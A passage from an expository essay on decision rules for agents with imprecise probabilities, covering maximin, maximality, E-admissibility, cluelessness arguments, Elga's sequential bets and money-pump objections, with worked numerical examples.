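A more serious problem for the suspicion is that this prior changes when the options change, even if the evidence stays the same. If B's prize goes up from 90 to 150, the least favourable prior moves from 9/19 to 0.6. If only A and S are on offer, the maximin agent takes S, which a Bayesian would do only if its p were at most 0.25. If only B and S are on offer, the maximin agent takes S again, but a Bayesian would do so only if its p were at least 0.72. A belief about whether the world is in state 1 should not change that much when only the bets on offer have changed. The least favourable prior is therefore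 better understood as a by-product of solving the decision problem than as something the agent believes. *Decision Theory Meets Linear Optimization Beyond Computation* (Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer) treats it this way, calculating least favourable priors by linear programming and using the theory of linear programs to work out when randomising helps.

Maximin also relies on shifting priors in a second sense. The agent scores each pure option using whichever distribution is worst for that option, so within one decision it evaluates A at p = 0.2 and B at p = 0.8. Hill describes maximin as a principle for picking a probability from the set based on the option being evaluated.

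The suspicion is still partly justified when the agent makes only one choice. If it selects a complete policy once, from a fixed list and with lotteries allowed, an observer can always find a prior in C that would justify the selection. In practice, though, a Bayesian agent's designer must choose p in advance, while a maximin agent's designer chooses a range of priors and the agent works out which p matters for the options it faces.

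### The complete class theorem

People who favour a single prior often appeal to the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. An option is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In the simplest version of the theorem, if there are finitely many states and options and the agent can choose any lottery over the options, then every admissible choice maximises expected utility under some prior.

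We can see why by plotting each option as a point, with its payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis. A is at (100, 0), B is at (0, 90) and S is at (25, 25), and the lotteries fill the triangle between them. The admissible choices lie on the edge from A to B, and S is well below that edge. For any p, points with equal expected value lie on a straight line with slope −p/(1 − p), so choosing a prior means choosing a slope. The edge from A to B has slope −0.9, which corresponds to p = 9/19. Every point on the edge is best for that prior, and A is also best for every higher p.

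Schervish and colleagues prove a related result for credal sets. Suppose a credal set C is closed and convex, and some option is not best under any distribution in C. Then there is a lottery over the options that are best under some distribution in C, and this lottery beats the rejected option under every distribution in C. If C contains all possible distributions, including those that make one state certain, the lottery beats the rejected option in every state.

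This constrains agents that can randomise. Anyone who takes S when the lottery is available gives up 22 units of expected payoff in every state. But maximin recommends the lottery over S, and the lottery is optimal under a prior in C, as the theorem requires. Without lotteries, S is admissible even though it is not best under any prior, so the theorem gives no reason to avoid it. The same is true if an opponent can read the agent's coin flips.

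The theorem also doesn't determine which prior to use. In the example, for every p from 0 to 1, including values that the evidence rules out, some admissible choice maximises expected utility under that p. And an agent whose choices fit some prior need not store that prior or compute with it.

The theorem also doesn't require one prior to fit separate decisions. An agent that takes S over A on one occasion and S over B on another makes an admissible choice each time, though no single p justifies both. But if the two choices concern the same draw of the state, they form one larger decision, in which taking S twice yields 50 while taking A and B yields at least 90. The theorem takes the list of states and payoffs as given, so it can't help an agent whose list leaves out the true state.

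Wald himself was no opponent of worst-case reasoning. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, an earlier version of their 1989 article, quote him as calling a minimax solution reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". (Minimax applied to losses is the same rule as maximin applied to utilities.)

### The axioms behind maximin

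Instead of asking which choices a prior can justify, Gilboa and Schmeidler asked which preferences are equivalent to using maximin. Their options are acts, each of which assigns a lottery over outcomes to every state. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state. They state six axioms:

- Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- Certainty-independence: if the agent prefers f to g, it also prefers a mixture of f with h to the same mixture of g with h, and the reverse holds too, provided h gives the same lottery in every state.
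- Continuity: if the agent ranks f above g and g above h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f is at least as good as g in every state, the agent ranks f at least as high as g.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent among all acts.

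The first five conditions hold if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability models such that the agent ranks each act f by its lowest expected utility over C, min<sub>p∈C</sub> E<sub>p</sub>(u(f)). The sixth condition makes C unique.

Maximin violates the full independence axiom, the counterpart of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that axiom, an agent who prefers f to g must still prefer f when both are mixed in the same way with any h. In the running example, S beats A by 25 to 20, but the preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with B. The mixture of A and B pays 50 in state 1 and 45 in state 2, so its lower expectation is 46. The mixture of S and B pays 12.5 and 57.5, so its lower expectation is 21.5. A gains more from the mixing because B pays in the state where A does not. A sure payoff provides no such hedge. When each option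 is mixed half and half with a sure 40, S stays ahead by 32.5 to 30.

Gilboa and Schmeidler defend the weaker axiom by arguing that ordinary independence ignores hedging, and that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary act. This seems a fair defence if the agent has no basis for a sharp p. To someone who thinks the agent always has such a basis, the reversal looks like the mistake that independence is meant to prevent.

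The uncertainty aversion axiom, which makes the agent cautious, is also open to question. Hill reports that people tend to prefer the urn with unknown contents when there are ten possible colours instead of two, which violates the axiom. Hurwicz's rule drops the axiom and can allow for both aversion to uncertainty and the preference Hill reports. Although C is unique, it reflects the agent's attitude to uncertainty as well as its beliefs. For two maximin agents with the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when its set contains the other's.

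### A penalty instead of a boundary

A credal set has a hard edge. In the example, maximin takes p = 0.2 fully into account and ignores p = 0.19. Robust control, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into macroeconomics, replaces the edge with a cost. The agent has a reference model q, its best guess, and ranks options by

min<sub>p</sub> [E<sub>p</sub>(u(f)) + θ R(p‖q)],

where p can be any distribution and R(p‖q) is the relative entropy of p from q. In the interpretation that Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gives, Nature tries to lower the agent's expected utility but must pay for every step away from q. The number θ measures how far the agent trusts its best guess. If θ is infinite, the agent simply maximises expected utility under q. Lanzani's rule for the gambling machine averages this formula over several reference models, with λ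 equal to 1/θ.

The interval from 0.2 to 0.8 doesn't specify a reference model, so the rule needs one as an extra assumption before it can compare A and S. If q is one half and θ is 50, A's score is lowest when the chance of state 1 is about 12 per cent. A's expected value is then 11.9 and the penalty for departing from q adds 16.4, so A scores 28.3, which is more than the 25 for S. Lowering θ to 30 reduces the penalty for any given departure, so A scores 19.7 and the agent prefers S.

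Both rules belong to a family in which the agent values each option f at the minimum, over models p, of E<sub>p</sub>(u(f)) + c(p), where c is a penalty function. Maximin sets c to zero for models in C and to infinity for all others. The penalty has to be high enough for some models. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if the agent allows for too many ways of being wrong, little useful can be said about the decision. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' proposal for the climate policy maker combines the two rules.

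The wider family satisfies the maximin axioms, but with a weaker form of certainty-independence. If an agent prefers one mixture to another when both contain the same constant, it must keep that preference when a different constant replaces the first, but its preference may change if the proportions do. The size of the stakes can therefore affect the agent's choice. With θ at 30, the agent above prefers S to A. If every payoff is divided by ten, A scores about 4.6 and S scores 2.5, so the agent prefers A. A maximin agent prefers S at either scale.

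Strzalecki proves that adding Savage's sure-thing principle, which maximin violates, narrows this family down to the relative-entropy penalty. With this penalty, the minimum in the formula equals −θ ln E<sub>q</sub>(exp(−u(f)/θ)), so when each option pays a fixed amount in each state, the agent ranks options as a Bayesian would who had the prior q and a stronger aversion to risk. "A prior in disguise" is therefore a fairer description of this rule than of maximin.

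How the states are defined affects which of Ellsberg's choices the rule can explain. In this version of the urn, the agent knows how many balls are black but not how the rest divide between red and yellow. If the states are the three ball colours, a penalised agent cannot prefer black to red and also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", because together those preferences violate the sure-thing principle. It can have both preferences if the states are the possible contents of the urn and the draw is a lottery with known odds. The extra caution then applies to the contents but not to the draw, much as in the smooth ambiguity model.

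An agent's prediction record can also determine which rule it ends up using. In Lanzani's model, if all of an agent's models are wrong and it judges them too leniently, it eventually maximises expected utility under those closest to the truth. If it judges them too harshly, it drifts towards maximin over all distributions that give no weight to outcomes whose true probability is zero. An agent that applies the standard statistical test falls between the two, and if its behaviour settles, it settles on the penalised rule.

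## Does a set of models leave the agent unable to decide?

A credal set can leave an agent without guidance or make it too cautious, depending on its decision rule. Under maximality or E-admissibility, a wide set can permit nearly every option. Under maximin, the agent nearly always reaches a decision, but a wide set can give every option a terrible worst case, so the agent chooses the option with the least bad one or does nothing.

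The options A, B and S show both problems. A pays 100 in state 1, B pays 90 in state 2, and S pays 25 in either state. Suppose the agent can't randomise, its best guess for the probability p of state 1 is 0.6, and its designer widens the set around that guess.

| Range of p | Value of A | Value of B | Value of S | Maximality permits | E-admissibility permits | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
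| 0.55 to 0.65 | 55 to 65 | 31.5 to 40.5 | 25 | A | A | A |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40 to 80 | 18 to 54 | 25 | A, B | A, B | A |
| 0.2 to 1 | 20 to 100 | 0 to 72 | 25 | A, B, S | A, B | S |

With the widest set, maximality permits every option and maximin selects S. E-admissibility still forbids S, but it can be just as unhelpful in other problems. Suppose a prize is in one of ten boxes and, for each box, the set includes a model in which the prize is almost certainly there. E-admissibility then permits the agent to open any box.

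Maximin makes an agent more obviously timid when something can go badly wrong. Suppose an agent that runs a factory can either repair a faulty valve or leave it alone. The repair is worth 10 and leaving the valve alone is worth 0, but either choice might lead to an explosion, which would subtract 1,000. The agent knows less about the effects of a repair, so its set of models allows any probability of an explosion from 0 to w if it repairs the valve, and from 0 to w/5 if it doesn't.

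| w | Lower expectation of repairing | Lower expectation of leaving alone | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | −1 | Repair |
| 2% | −10 | −4 | Leave alone |
| 50% | −490 | −100 | Leave alone |

The agent stops repairing the valve once w passes 1.25 per cent, because the two ranges differ. If both ran from 0 to w, repairing would stay 10 ahead however large w became. Maximin therefore discourages actions whose effects the agent understands less well than those of the alternatives. This includes most new actions. An agent that uses maximality doesn't become timid in this way, but once w reaches 1 per cent it may either repair the valve or not.

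### Is any width useful?

One critic of both rules argues that no width of set is useful. A set wide enough to spare the agent from knowing the probabilities makes nearly everything permissible under maximality and nearly everything catastrophic under maximin, while a narrower set requires almost as much knowledge as a single prior. A defender of maximality replies that permitting nearly everything may be the correct verdict when the evidence is weak. On this view, calling that verdict a disaster assumes that the agent ought to know what to do, and we shouldn't adjust our beliefs just to get the guidance we want. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes beliefs represented by a set of probabilities as suspended judgment, rather than a definite probability that might change on reflection. The critic still thinks that if a way of organising one's thinking leads to disaster, that is a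 good reason not to adopt it.

The critic's dilemma arises when the possible loss is very large compared with the ordinary differences between options. Suppose one option is better by d in every model, apart from a possible loss L. The models differ on how much the option raises the probability of that loss, and the highest estimate is w. Under maximality, the agent prefers the option only if d is greater than wL. For the valve, d is 10 and L is 1,000, so w must be below 1 per cent. If the loss from an explosion were only 50, w could be almost 20 per cent, and a fairly ignorant agent would still have a clear preference. If the loss were a billion, w would have to be below one in a hundred million.

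The defender's reply seems strong as an answer about what it is reasonable to believe, but it is less useful to someone designing an agent. If the agent's decision rule permits every action, some other part of its program will determine which one it takes.

### Cluelessness

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) gives the most detailed example of a choice with very large stakes. A donor who cares only about doing the most good is choosing between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience. The direct effects clearly favor bed nets, but the indirect effects are uncertain. Studies disagree about how much families reduce births when fewer children die, so bed nets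 might raise or lower the future population, and a larger population might be good or bad. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction.

Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, saving one life is worth as much as reducing the probability of extinction by one in 10<sup>16</sup>. Maximality therefore permits the donor to choose Make-A-Wish if, under even one distribution in the donor's set, funding bed nets rather than wishes raises the probability of extinction by more than that for each life saved.

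E-admissibility might be stricter. If bed nets do badly under a distribution because they increase the population, a family-planning charity would probably do better than Make-A-Wish there. Make-A-Wish might then never be the best option, even though no single alternative beats it under every distribution. Mogensen isn't sure that charities with such reliable effects exist.

Mogensen also admits that he can't prove the donor's set must be this wide, because philosophers have no accepted account of how wide a set should be. Roger White proposed that it should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. James Joyce gave a counterexample in which a coin is drawn at random from an urn where every coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails. The evidence leaves open every bias, but the probability of heads is plainly one half. Mogensen doesn't insist on maximality,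 and is inclined to think the usual rankings of charities are right, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues more broadly that we understand the possible consequences of our actions so coarsely, and are unaware of so many of them, that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. He allows that other kinds of reasons can still guide us. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, suggests testing this argument by starting with a contrived choice about a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe, then gradually adding realistic uncertainties to see where the preference about pressing it disappears.

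The argument is strongest against an agent whose goals cover the whole future. An agent that cares only about this week's output from one factory has a much smaller L, so it can use a wide set of models and still be able to decide.

### Should one model have a veto?

Under maximality, a single distribution in the set can block a preference. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, imagines an action whose expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges across the set from just below zero to a million. The agent then has no preference between acting and doing nothing. Slight evidence that moves the bottom of the range just above zero makes the action strictly better. This is awkward if, as Vinding argues, nobody can say exactly where the edge of the set lies.

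A contributor to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) makes a related complaint about an agent that puts the probability that an AI pause would reduce existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65. Maximality permits the agent to support the pause, oppose it or ignore it. A Bayesian with a probability of exactly 0.5 would have the same freedom, so the range's lean towards the pause seems to make no difference. It makes none to the immediate choice, but it does affect how the agent would respond to new evidence. Raising the bottom of the range by a little over 0.05 would settle the matter in favour of the pause, but settling it against the pause would require lowering the top by more than 0.15. Someone replying to a similar complaint in *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* asks whether the problem is maximality itself or the use of imprecise beliefs at all.

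Vinding would prefer a rule that allows degrees of preference. When an action's range straddles zero, he divides its midpoint by half its width. A range from −1 to 100 scores 49.5/50.5, or about 0.98, which is close to a full preference for acting. When neither of two actions is better under every distribution, he compares them by the difference between their midpoints.

*Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) collects comments from the judges of an essay competition on cluelessness. In one, Jesse Clifton objects that adding the same background consequences to both actions can reverse this comparison. For example, if A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four distributions, and B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2, then A has the higher midpoint, 0 against −1. Adding background consequences worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 to each changes A's range to −2 to 0 and B's to −1 to 1, so B then has the higher midpoint. Vinding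 answers that the background may matter to what we expect overall, even though it is the same for both actions.

The midpoint rule is also sensitive to outliers. If every distribution but one values an action at −1 and the last values it at 100, the midpoint is 49.5, and the agent takes the action because of its single most optimistic model. Ignoring a thin margin of distributions at the edge of the set would limit the influence of outliers in both directions, but someone would have to choose how wide to make that margin.

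### Letting evidence set the width

A relevant record can help the agent narrow the set. Suppose the rich arm of the gambling machine springs its trap on an unknown fraction t of pulls. Each pull of that arm is then worth about 0.7 − 1,000t on average, which beats the poor arm's 0.3 when t is below 0.0004. One way to bound the set is to drop every value of t that gives the record so far less than a 5 per cent chance. After n pulls without a trap, the highest remaining value is about 3/n, so a maximin agent would choose the rich arm after watching about 7,500 pulls without a trap.

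This method guides the agent without a prior over t, though someone still has to choose the 5 per cent cut-off. The method also assumes that the machine behaves the same way on every pull. There is no record of repeated trials for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

### The meteor

Infra-Bayesianism has a different way to keep a wide set from dominating the choice. The agent can treat several credal sets as rival hypotheses and give each one an ordinary probability. For each action, it finds the lowest expected value under each hypothesis, then averages these values, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities.

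Suppose the agent is choosing between the two arms of a safe machine, worth 0.7 and 0.3, and a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. The agent assigns 95 per cent probability to the hypothesis that the machine works normally and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that anything at all could happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is that the agent dies, whichever arm it pulls. If death scores 0, the arms are worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. If death scores −1,000, both values fall by 50 and the better arm is still 0.38 ahead. The second hypothesis doesn't affect the choice because its worst case is the same for both arms. A hypothesis under which every action led to the same excellent outcome wouldn't affect the choice either.

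The hypothesis would still affect the choice under maximality. "Anything could happen" includes models in which the meteor strikes only if the agent pulls the rich arm. With death at −1,000, the rich arm is worse by about 50 in such a model, so maximality permits either arm. Maximin avoids this problem because it scores each arm by its own worst case, and the two worst cases are equally bad.

The result also depends on the agent having an ordinary probability for the meteor hypothesis. If the meteor is purely ambiguous, the set contains one model in which it certainly strikes and another in which it certainly doesn't. With death at 0, both arms then have a lower expectation of 0, so maximin is indifferent between them. If the agent could instead say its goodbyes, worth 0.1 whether or not the meteor strikes, maximin would choose that. With the 95 per cent and 5 per cent weights, it would reject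 the goodbyes in favour of an arm with a lower expectation of 0.665. The agent would still make a quick farewell call, but only if the value lost by calling in the normal case was less than a nineteenth of the value gained if the meteor struck.

The agent can decide with only an upper limit on the probability of the meteor hypothesis, rather than an exact value. If that limit is below 6/7, or about 86 per cent, the rich arm beats the goodbyes. But somebody has to supply the limit, and an agent that is completely ignorant about the meteor doesn't have one.

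Specific dangers also affect the choice. If the agent gives the 5 per cent to the hypothesis that the machine is the risky kind, the rich arm is worth 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 9.3 = 0.2, so the agent pulls the poor arm. Mixing hypotheses keeps general doom from affecting the choice, but the agent still needs a sensible weight for each danger that threatens some actions more than others.

### Choosing among permitted options

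An agent that uses maximality or E-admissibility needs a further rule for choosing among the options that remain. People seem to do this easily. Someone who is moving abroad and can take either a Fabergé egg or a wedding album might toss a coin, and might still toss it after remembering that there is $10 inside the egg. Defenders of incomplete preferences take this as a sign that neither option is better but the two aren't exactly equal. A critic of both rules gave a Bayesian explanation, that tossing a coin saves the effort of further thought.

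Levi himself proposed applying E-admissibility first and then using maximin to choose among the remaining options. With the widest set in the first table, A and B remain, and the agent takes A because its lower expectation is 20 and B's is 0. Using maximin alone, the agent would have picked S. In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz develops a suggestion by the philosopher Sarah Moss that a person with imprecise probabilities should identify with one precise probability when making a decision. An agent built this way would make each choice as a Bayesian would, but it could use a different probability for the next choice.

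In his winning entry in the cluelessness competition, Elliott Thornley also reaches a position close to ordinary Bayesian practice. He rules out any option that isn't best under any distribution, since a lottery would beat it, and recommends an option that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. Clifton considers this weak support for an option, because the same option may look terrible under another distribution in the set.

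*The Learning Trap* (2026) compares tie-breaking rules by simulation. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay for the same competition under a person's direction. Each agent had 500 steps in which to choose among ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. Two agents had the same credal set. The cautious one took the safe option unless some project beat it under every distribution. In 300 runs it never tried a project, so it never gathered the evidence that would have narrowed its set, and it scored zero. The other picked at random among the permitted options and scored about 670 on average. A Bayesian agent averaged 661, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

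The two agents had the same beliefs, so the paralysis in this setting came from the default. But none of the projects was catastrophic, so picking at random could do little harm. On the gambling machine, maximality permits both arms when the agent's probabilities for the risky world range from 1 to 50 per cent. In the risky world, an agent that picked between the arms at random would average 4.8 units less per pull than one that always pulled the poor arm, until it learned which arm was better.

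### When is it safe to do nothing?

*The Learning Trap* also includes a case in which doing nothing is sensible. The agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite effects, has no evidence about which is better, and never sees the result. Acting on a best guess earned 0.001 on average, the same as tossing a coin and indistinguishable from zero. Abstaining earned exactly zero without the risk. In his reply to the essay, DiGiovanni says he never recommended inaction as a default. Two options being incomparable is no reason to favour doing nothing.

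In both simulations, the value of abstaining was known to be zero, but real machines seldom have such an option. A robot arm's controller always sends some signal to its motors, and a signal of zero may make the arm drop whatever it is holding. A chatbot that declines to answer a question about chest pain has still given a response, and the user may act on it. The designer has to treat "do nothing" as one more option, with its own range of expected values. Suppose that in the factory, the probability of an explosion can be as high as 2w if the agent leaves the faulty valve alone and as high as w if it repairs the valve. The lower expectations are then −2,000w and 10 − 1,000w, so a maximin agent repairs the valve however wide the set is.

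A default action is safe if it can do little harm under every plausible model, counting the harm from delay. Pausing to ask an operator is a good default if the tank isn't about to overflow.

The loss from delay depends on how long the agent has left and whether it can recover from a mistake. In another model from *The Learning Trap*, an agent can stay with familiar work that yields 1 per step or try something unfamiliar. The unfamiliar work either yields 2 per step or loses 50 once, after which the agent returns to the familiar work. With 100 steps left, trying it is better if the probability of success is above 34 per cent. With 500 steps left, the threshold is 9 per cent. If the probabilities of success in the agent's set range from 15 to 90 per cent, maximality permits either policy with 100 steps left but requires the agent to try the unfamiliar work with 500. DiGiovanni objects that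 we don't know how long we have, and that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all the ones that matter.

The result also changes if failure destroys the agent instead of causing a loss of 50. Trying the unfamiliar work then yields 2 per step if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the probability of success has to be above one half to beat the familiar work, however many steps remain. If the probabilities in the agent's set range from 15 to 90 per cent, maximality permits it to stay with the familiar work, and maximin requires it to.

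## Can such an agent be exploited through a series of bets?

Someone offers an agent two bets on tomorrow's weather, one right after the other. Bet A loses 10 if it rains and wins 15 if it stays dry. Bet B wins 15 if it rains and loses 10 if it stays dry, so an agent that takes both gains 5 whatever the weather. The agent knows from the start that it will be offered both bets, learns nothing about the weather in between, and cares only about money. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses these bets to argue that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities. Elga's main premise is that no rational agent in this position would refuse both bets.

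A Bayesian who assigns rain a probability of p values bet A at 15 − 25p and bet B at 25p − 10. It takes A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so it never refuses both. Now suppose an agent's credal set allows any probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.8. On its own, bet A has a lowest expected value of −5, and bet B has one of −7.5. A maximin agent that considers each bet only when it arrives refuses both and ends up with nothing.

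### Looking ahead to the second bet

Elga's paper counted maximin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. But an agent that knows both bets are coming can reason backwards from the second.

| First choice | Lower expectation if it then takes B | Lower expectation if it then refuses B | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A | 5 | −5 | Takes B |
| Refuses A | −7.5 | 0 | Refuses B |

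Taking A therefore leads to a sure 5, while refusing it leads to 0, so the maximin agent takes A and then B. Once it holds A, bet B insures it against a loss on A. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts that maximin escapes his argument. He credits Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, and also Teddy Seidenfeld, who had pressed closely related points in a long email exchange. He adds that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

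Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a maximin agent takes at least one of the bets, whatever the range of its probabilities, if it knows its own credal set, knows that the set will not change, and trusts itself to remember its first choice and make the second rationally. Without that trust, the agent may refuse both bets. If it expected to refuse B after taking A, it would value A at −5 and turn it down.

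In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) doubts that an agent with imprecise probabilities can predict itself in this way. A person who has only glimpsed a jar of sweets might answer on a whim when asked whether it holds at least 150, and could easily have answered differently. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet in the same unstable way, so they can't work out now what they will do about the second bet. This is a fair objection to maximin as a description of people, but it is much weaker against a program that calculates lower expectations, because the program can work out its second choice in advance.

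### Rules that permit several choices

Under E-admissibility, foresight does not always stop the agent from refusing both bets. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take or refuse B, whatever it does about A. At p = 0.8, refusing A is then worth 5 on average and taking A is worth 0, so the agent may refuse A. It may then refuse B as well, because refusing is better at p = 0.1. Chandler proves that E-admissibility and maximality can both permit this outcome even when the agent has all the self-knowledge that prevented it under maximin.

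The obvious fix is to require an agent that has refused A to take B. Elga considers several ways of doing this and rejects them all. An agent that bets on the midpoint of its range, here 45 per cent, has the precise betting odds that the range was meant to avoid. An agent that narrows its range to fit its first choice changes its mind about the weather without any evidence. Elga argues against requiring an agent to follow a plan by comparing two cases involving Sally, who cares only about money. In one she has refused A and is now offered B, and in the other she is only ever offered B. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and so are the monetary results of taking or refusing B. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in the first case and leave her free to refuse it in the second. He also finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

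That argument is about what Sally has reason to do once A is no longer available. Someone designing an agent has a different reason to make it follow plans. An agent built to take B after refusing A will never miss the sure gain.

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, looks for a solution that doesn't depend on the past. Sud's agent takes A because either choice about B then completes an acceptable sequence. Refusing A would risk ending up with neither bet. Sud proves that this works for any finite series of two-way choices between bets on the same proposition, but then gives a harder puzzle in which it fails. A contestant who knows nothing about whether a proposition q is true opens one of doors 1, 2 and 3, then one of doors 4, 5 and 6, and receives the total of the two payoffs. Each cell shows the total if q is true, followed by the total if q is false.

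| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13, 1 | 5, 9 | 11, 7 |
| Door 2 | 9, 6 | 1, 14 | 7, 12 |
| Door 3 | 12, 3 | 4, 11 | 10, 9 |

Door 4 adds 4 if q is true and subtracts 4 if it is false, door 5 does the reverse, and door 6 always adds 2. Each is best for some probability of q, so E-admissibility permits all three at the second step. Whether or not q is true, doors 1 and 5 together pay less than doors 2 and 6, and so do doors 3 and 5. Doors 2 and 4 likewise pay less than doors 1 and 6. So whichever door the contestant opens first, the rule permits a second door that makes the pair certain to pay less than another pair. A maximin agent that looks ahead avoids this by opening doors 3 and 6, which guarantee 9. An agent with a more permissive rule could avoid it by remembering which pairs were once available.

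Sarah Moss's proposal that an agent should identify with one distribution in its set also handles Elga's bets, as long as the agent doesn't switch distributions between them. Susanna Rinard agrees that the agent may not refuse both bets. She argues that refusing both is definitely impermissible because no distribution in the set recommends it, but that it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse either one alone.

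Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, shows that these two proposals and Sud's all rule out a pattern of preferences that helped to motivate credal sets. Suppose an agent faces Ellsberg's two choices in quick succession, with a separate draw from the same urn for each. It wants the bet with known chances each time: black (30 of the 90 balls) rather than red, and then "red or yellow" (the other 60) rather than "black or yellow". Maximin recommends this pattern, but the three proposals don't allow it because no single distribution supports both preferences.

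Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's conditions are too strong. They say a decision rule should never require the agent to accept a sure loss, but may permit it to. This is a reasonable standard for irrationality, but it is less reassuring to a designer, because an agent whose rule permits a sure loss might accept one.

### Trading in a circle

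An agent that refuses both of Elga's bets forgoes a sure gain but keeps everything it started with. In a money pump, the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The standard example in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and ends up paying to get back where they started. An agent that prefers an option only when it has higher expected utility under every distribution in its set has no such cycle. Its preferences are instead incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

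Suppose ticket X pays 100 in state 1, ticket Y pays 90 in state 2, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.2 and 0.8. A dealer offers to swap the agent's X for Y, and then to swap Y back for X minus a fee of 1. Maximality permits both swaps because, even with the fee, neither ticket is better than the other under every distribution. The agent ends up with its original ticket and 1 unit less in either state. If the accumulated fees are deducted only from X, the dealer can repeat this 62 times before Y is better under every distribution. If the dealer reduces the value of both tickets, the cycle can continue indefinitely.

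A maximin agent refuses the first swap, because the lowest expected value across its models is 20 for X and 18 for Y. An agent with incomplete preferences could protect itself by swapping only for something it strictly prefers, but if the dealer planned to swap X for Y and then Y for X plus a bonus of 1, the agent would refuse the first swap and never get the bonus.

In Elliott Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences, the agent remembers which options it has turned down and never chooses one that is worse than any of them. After giving up X, it may keep Y, but it won't accept X with a fee attached. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley stresses that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions about how an agent chooses. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies the crucial assumption as decision-tree separability,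 which says that whether an option is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach. Elga relied on much the same principle in Sally's case.

John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences were harmless, using the example of an agent that would never trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell retract that claim and argue that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some available alternative.

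In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies with a rule for choosing whole plans. The agent rejects any plan that is worse than another plan still open to it, and among the rest it avoids those that were worse than a plan available earlier. If the dealer is offering the bonus, "keep X" is worse than "swap twice", so the agent makes the first swap. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule neither accepts sure losses nor forgoes sure gains, provided its preferences contain no cycles. The proofs cover uncertainty only with precise probabilities, so the gaps in preference come from the agent's values. The results also hold for a credal set if the agent learns nothing between choices, because each distribution's ranking of the tickets then stays the same.

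One objection is that an agent protected in this way just behaves like some expected-utility maximiser. If it swaps X for Y and then refuses to go back, it acts like a Bayesian who gives state 1 a probability of 0.4. According to a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen's rule merely completes the agent's preferences at the first step. If the objection were right, the agent wouldn't be exploitable, since a dealer can't pump an expected-utility maximiser. But the objection isn't always true, because maximality also permits a sure 25 instead of X or Y, which no expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would choose.

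The objection matters more for Thornley and Petersen, who hope to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that have no preference about whether someone presses their shutdown button. A gap in preferences that closed after the first choice would be of little use for this. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay all along. Petersen also proves that if an agent faces choices it had not foreseen, some gaps in its preferences remain however many choices it makes.

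*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports the defenders, noting that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent ranking. Preferences based on unanimous agreement within a credal set meet that condition, since any one distribution in the set provides such a ranking.

### A pump for maximin

Maximin avoids the circular trade because it ranks every pair of options. But Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, construct a money pump that works on agents with complete preferences, even if they look ahead.

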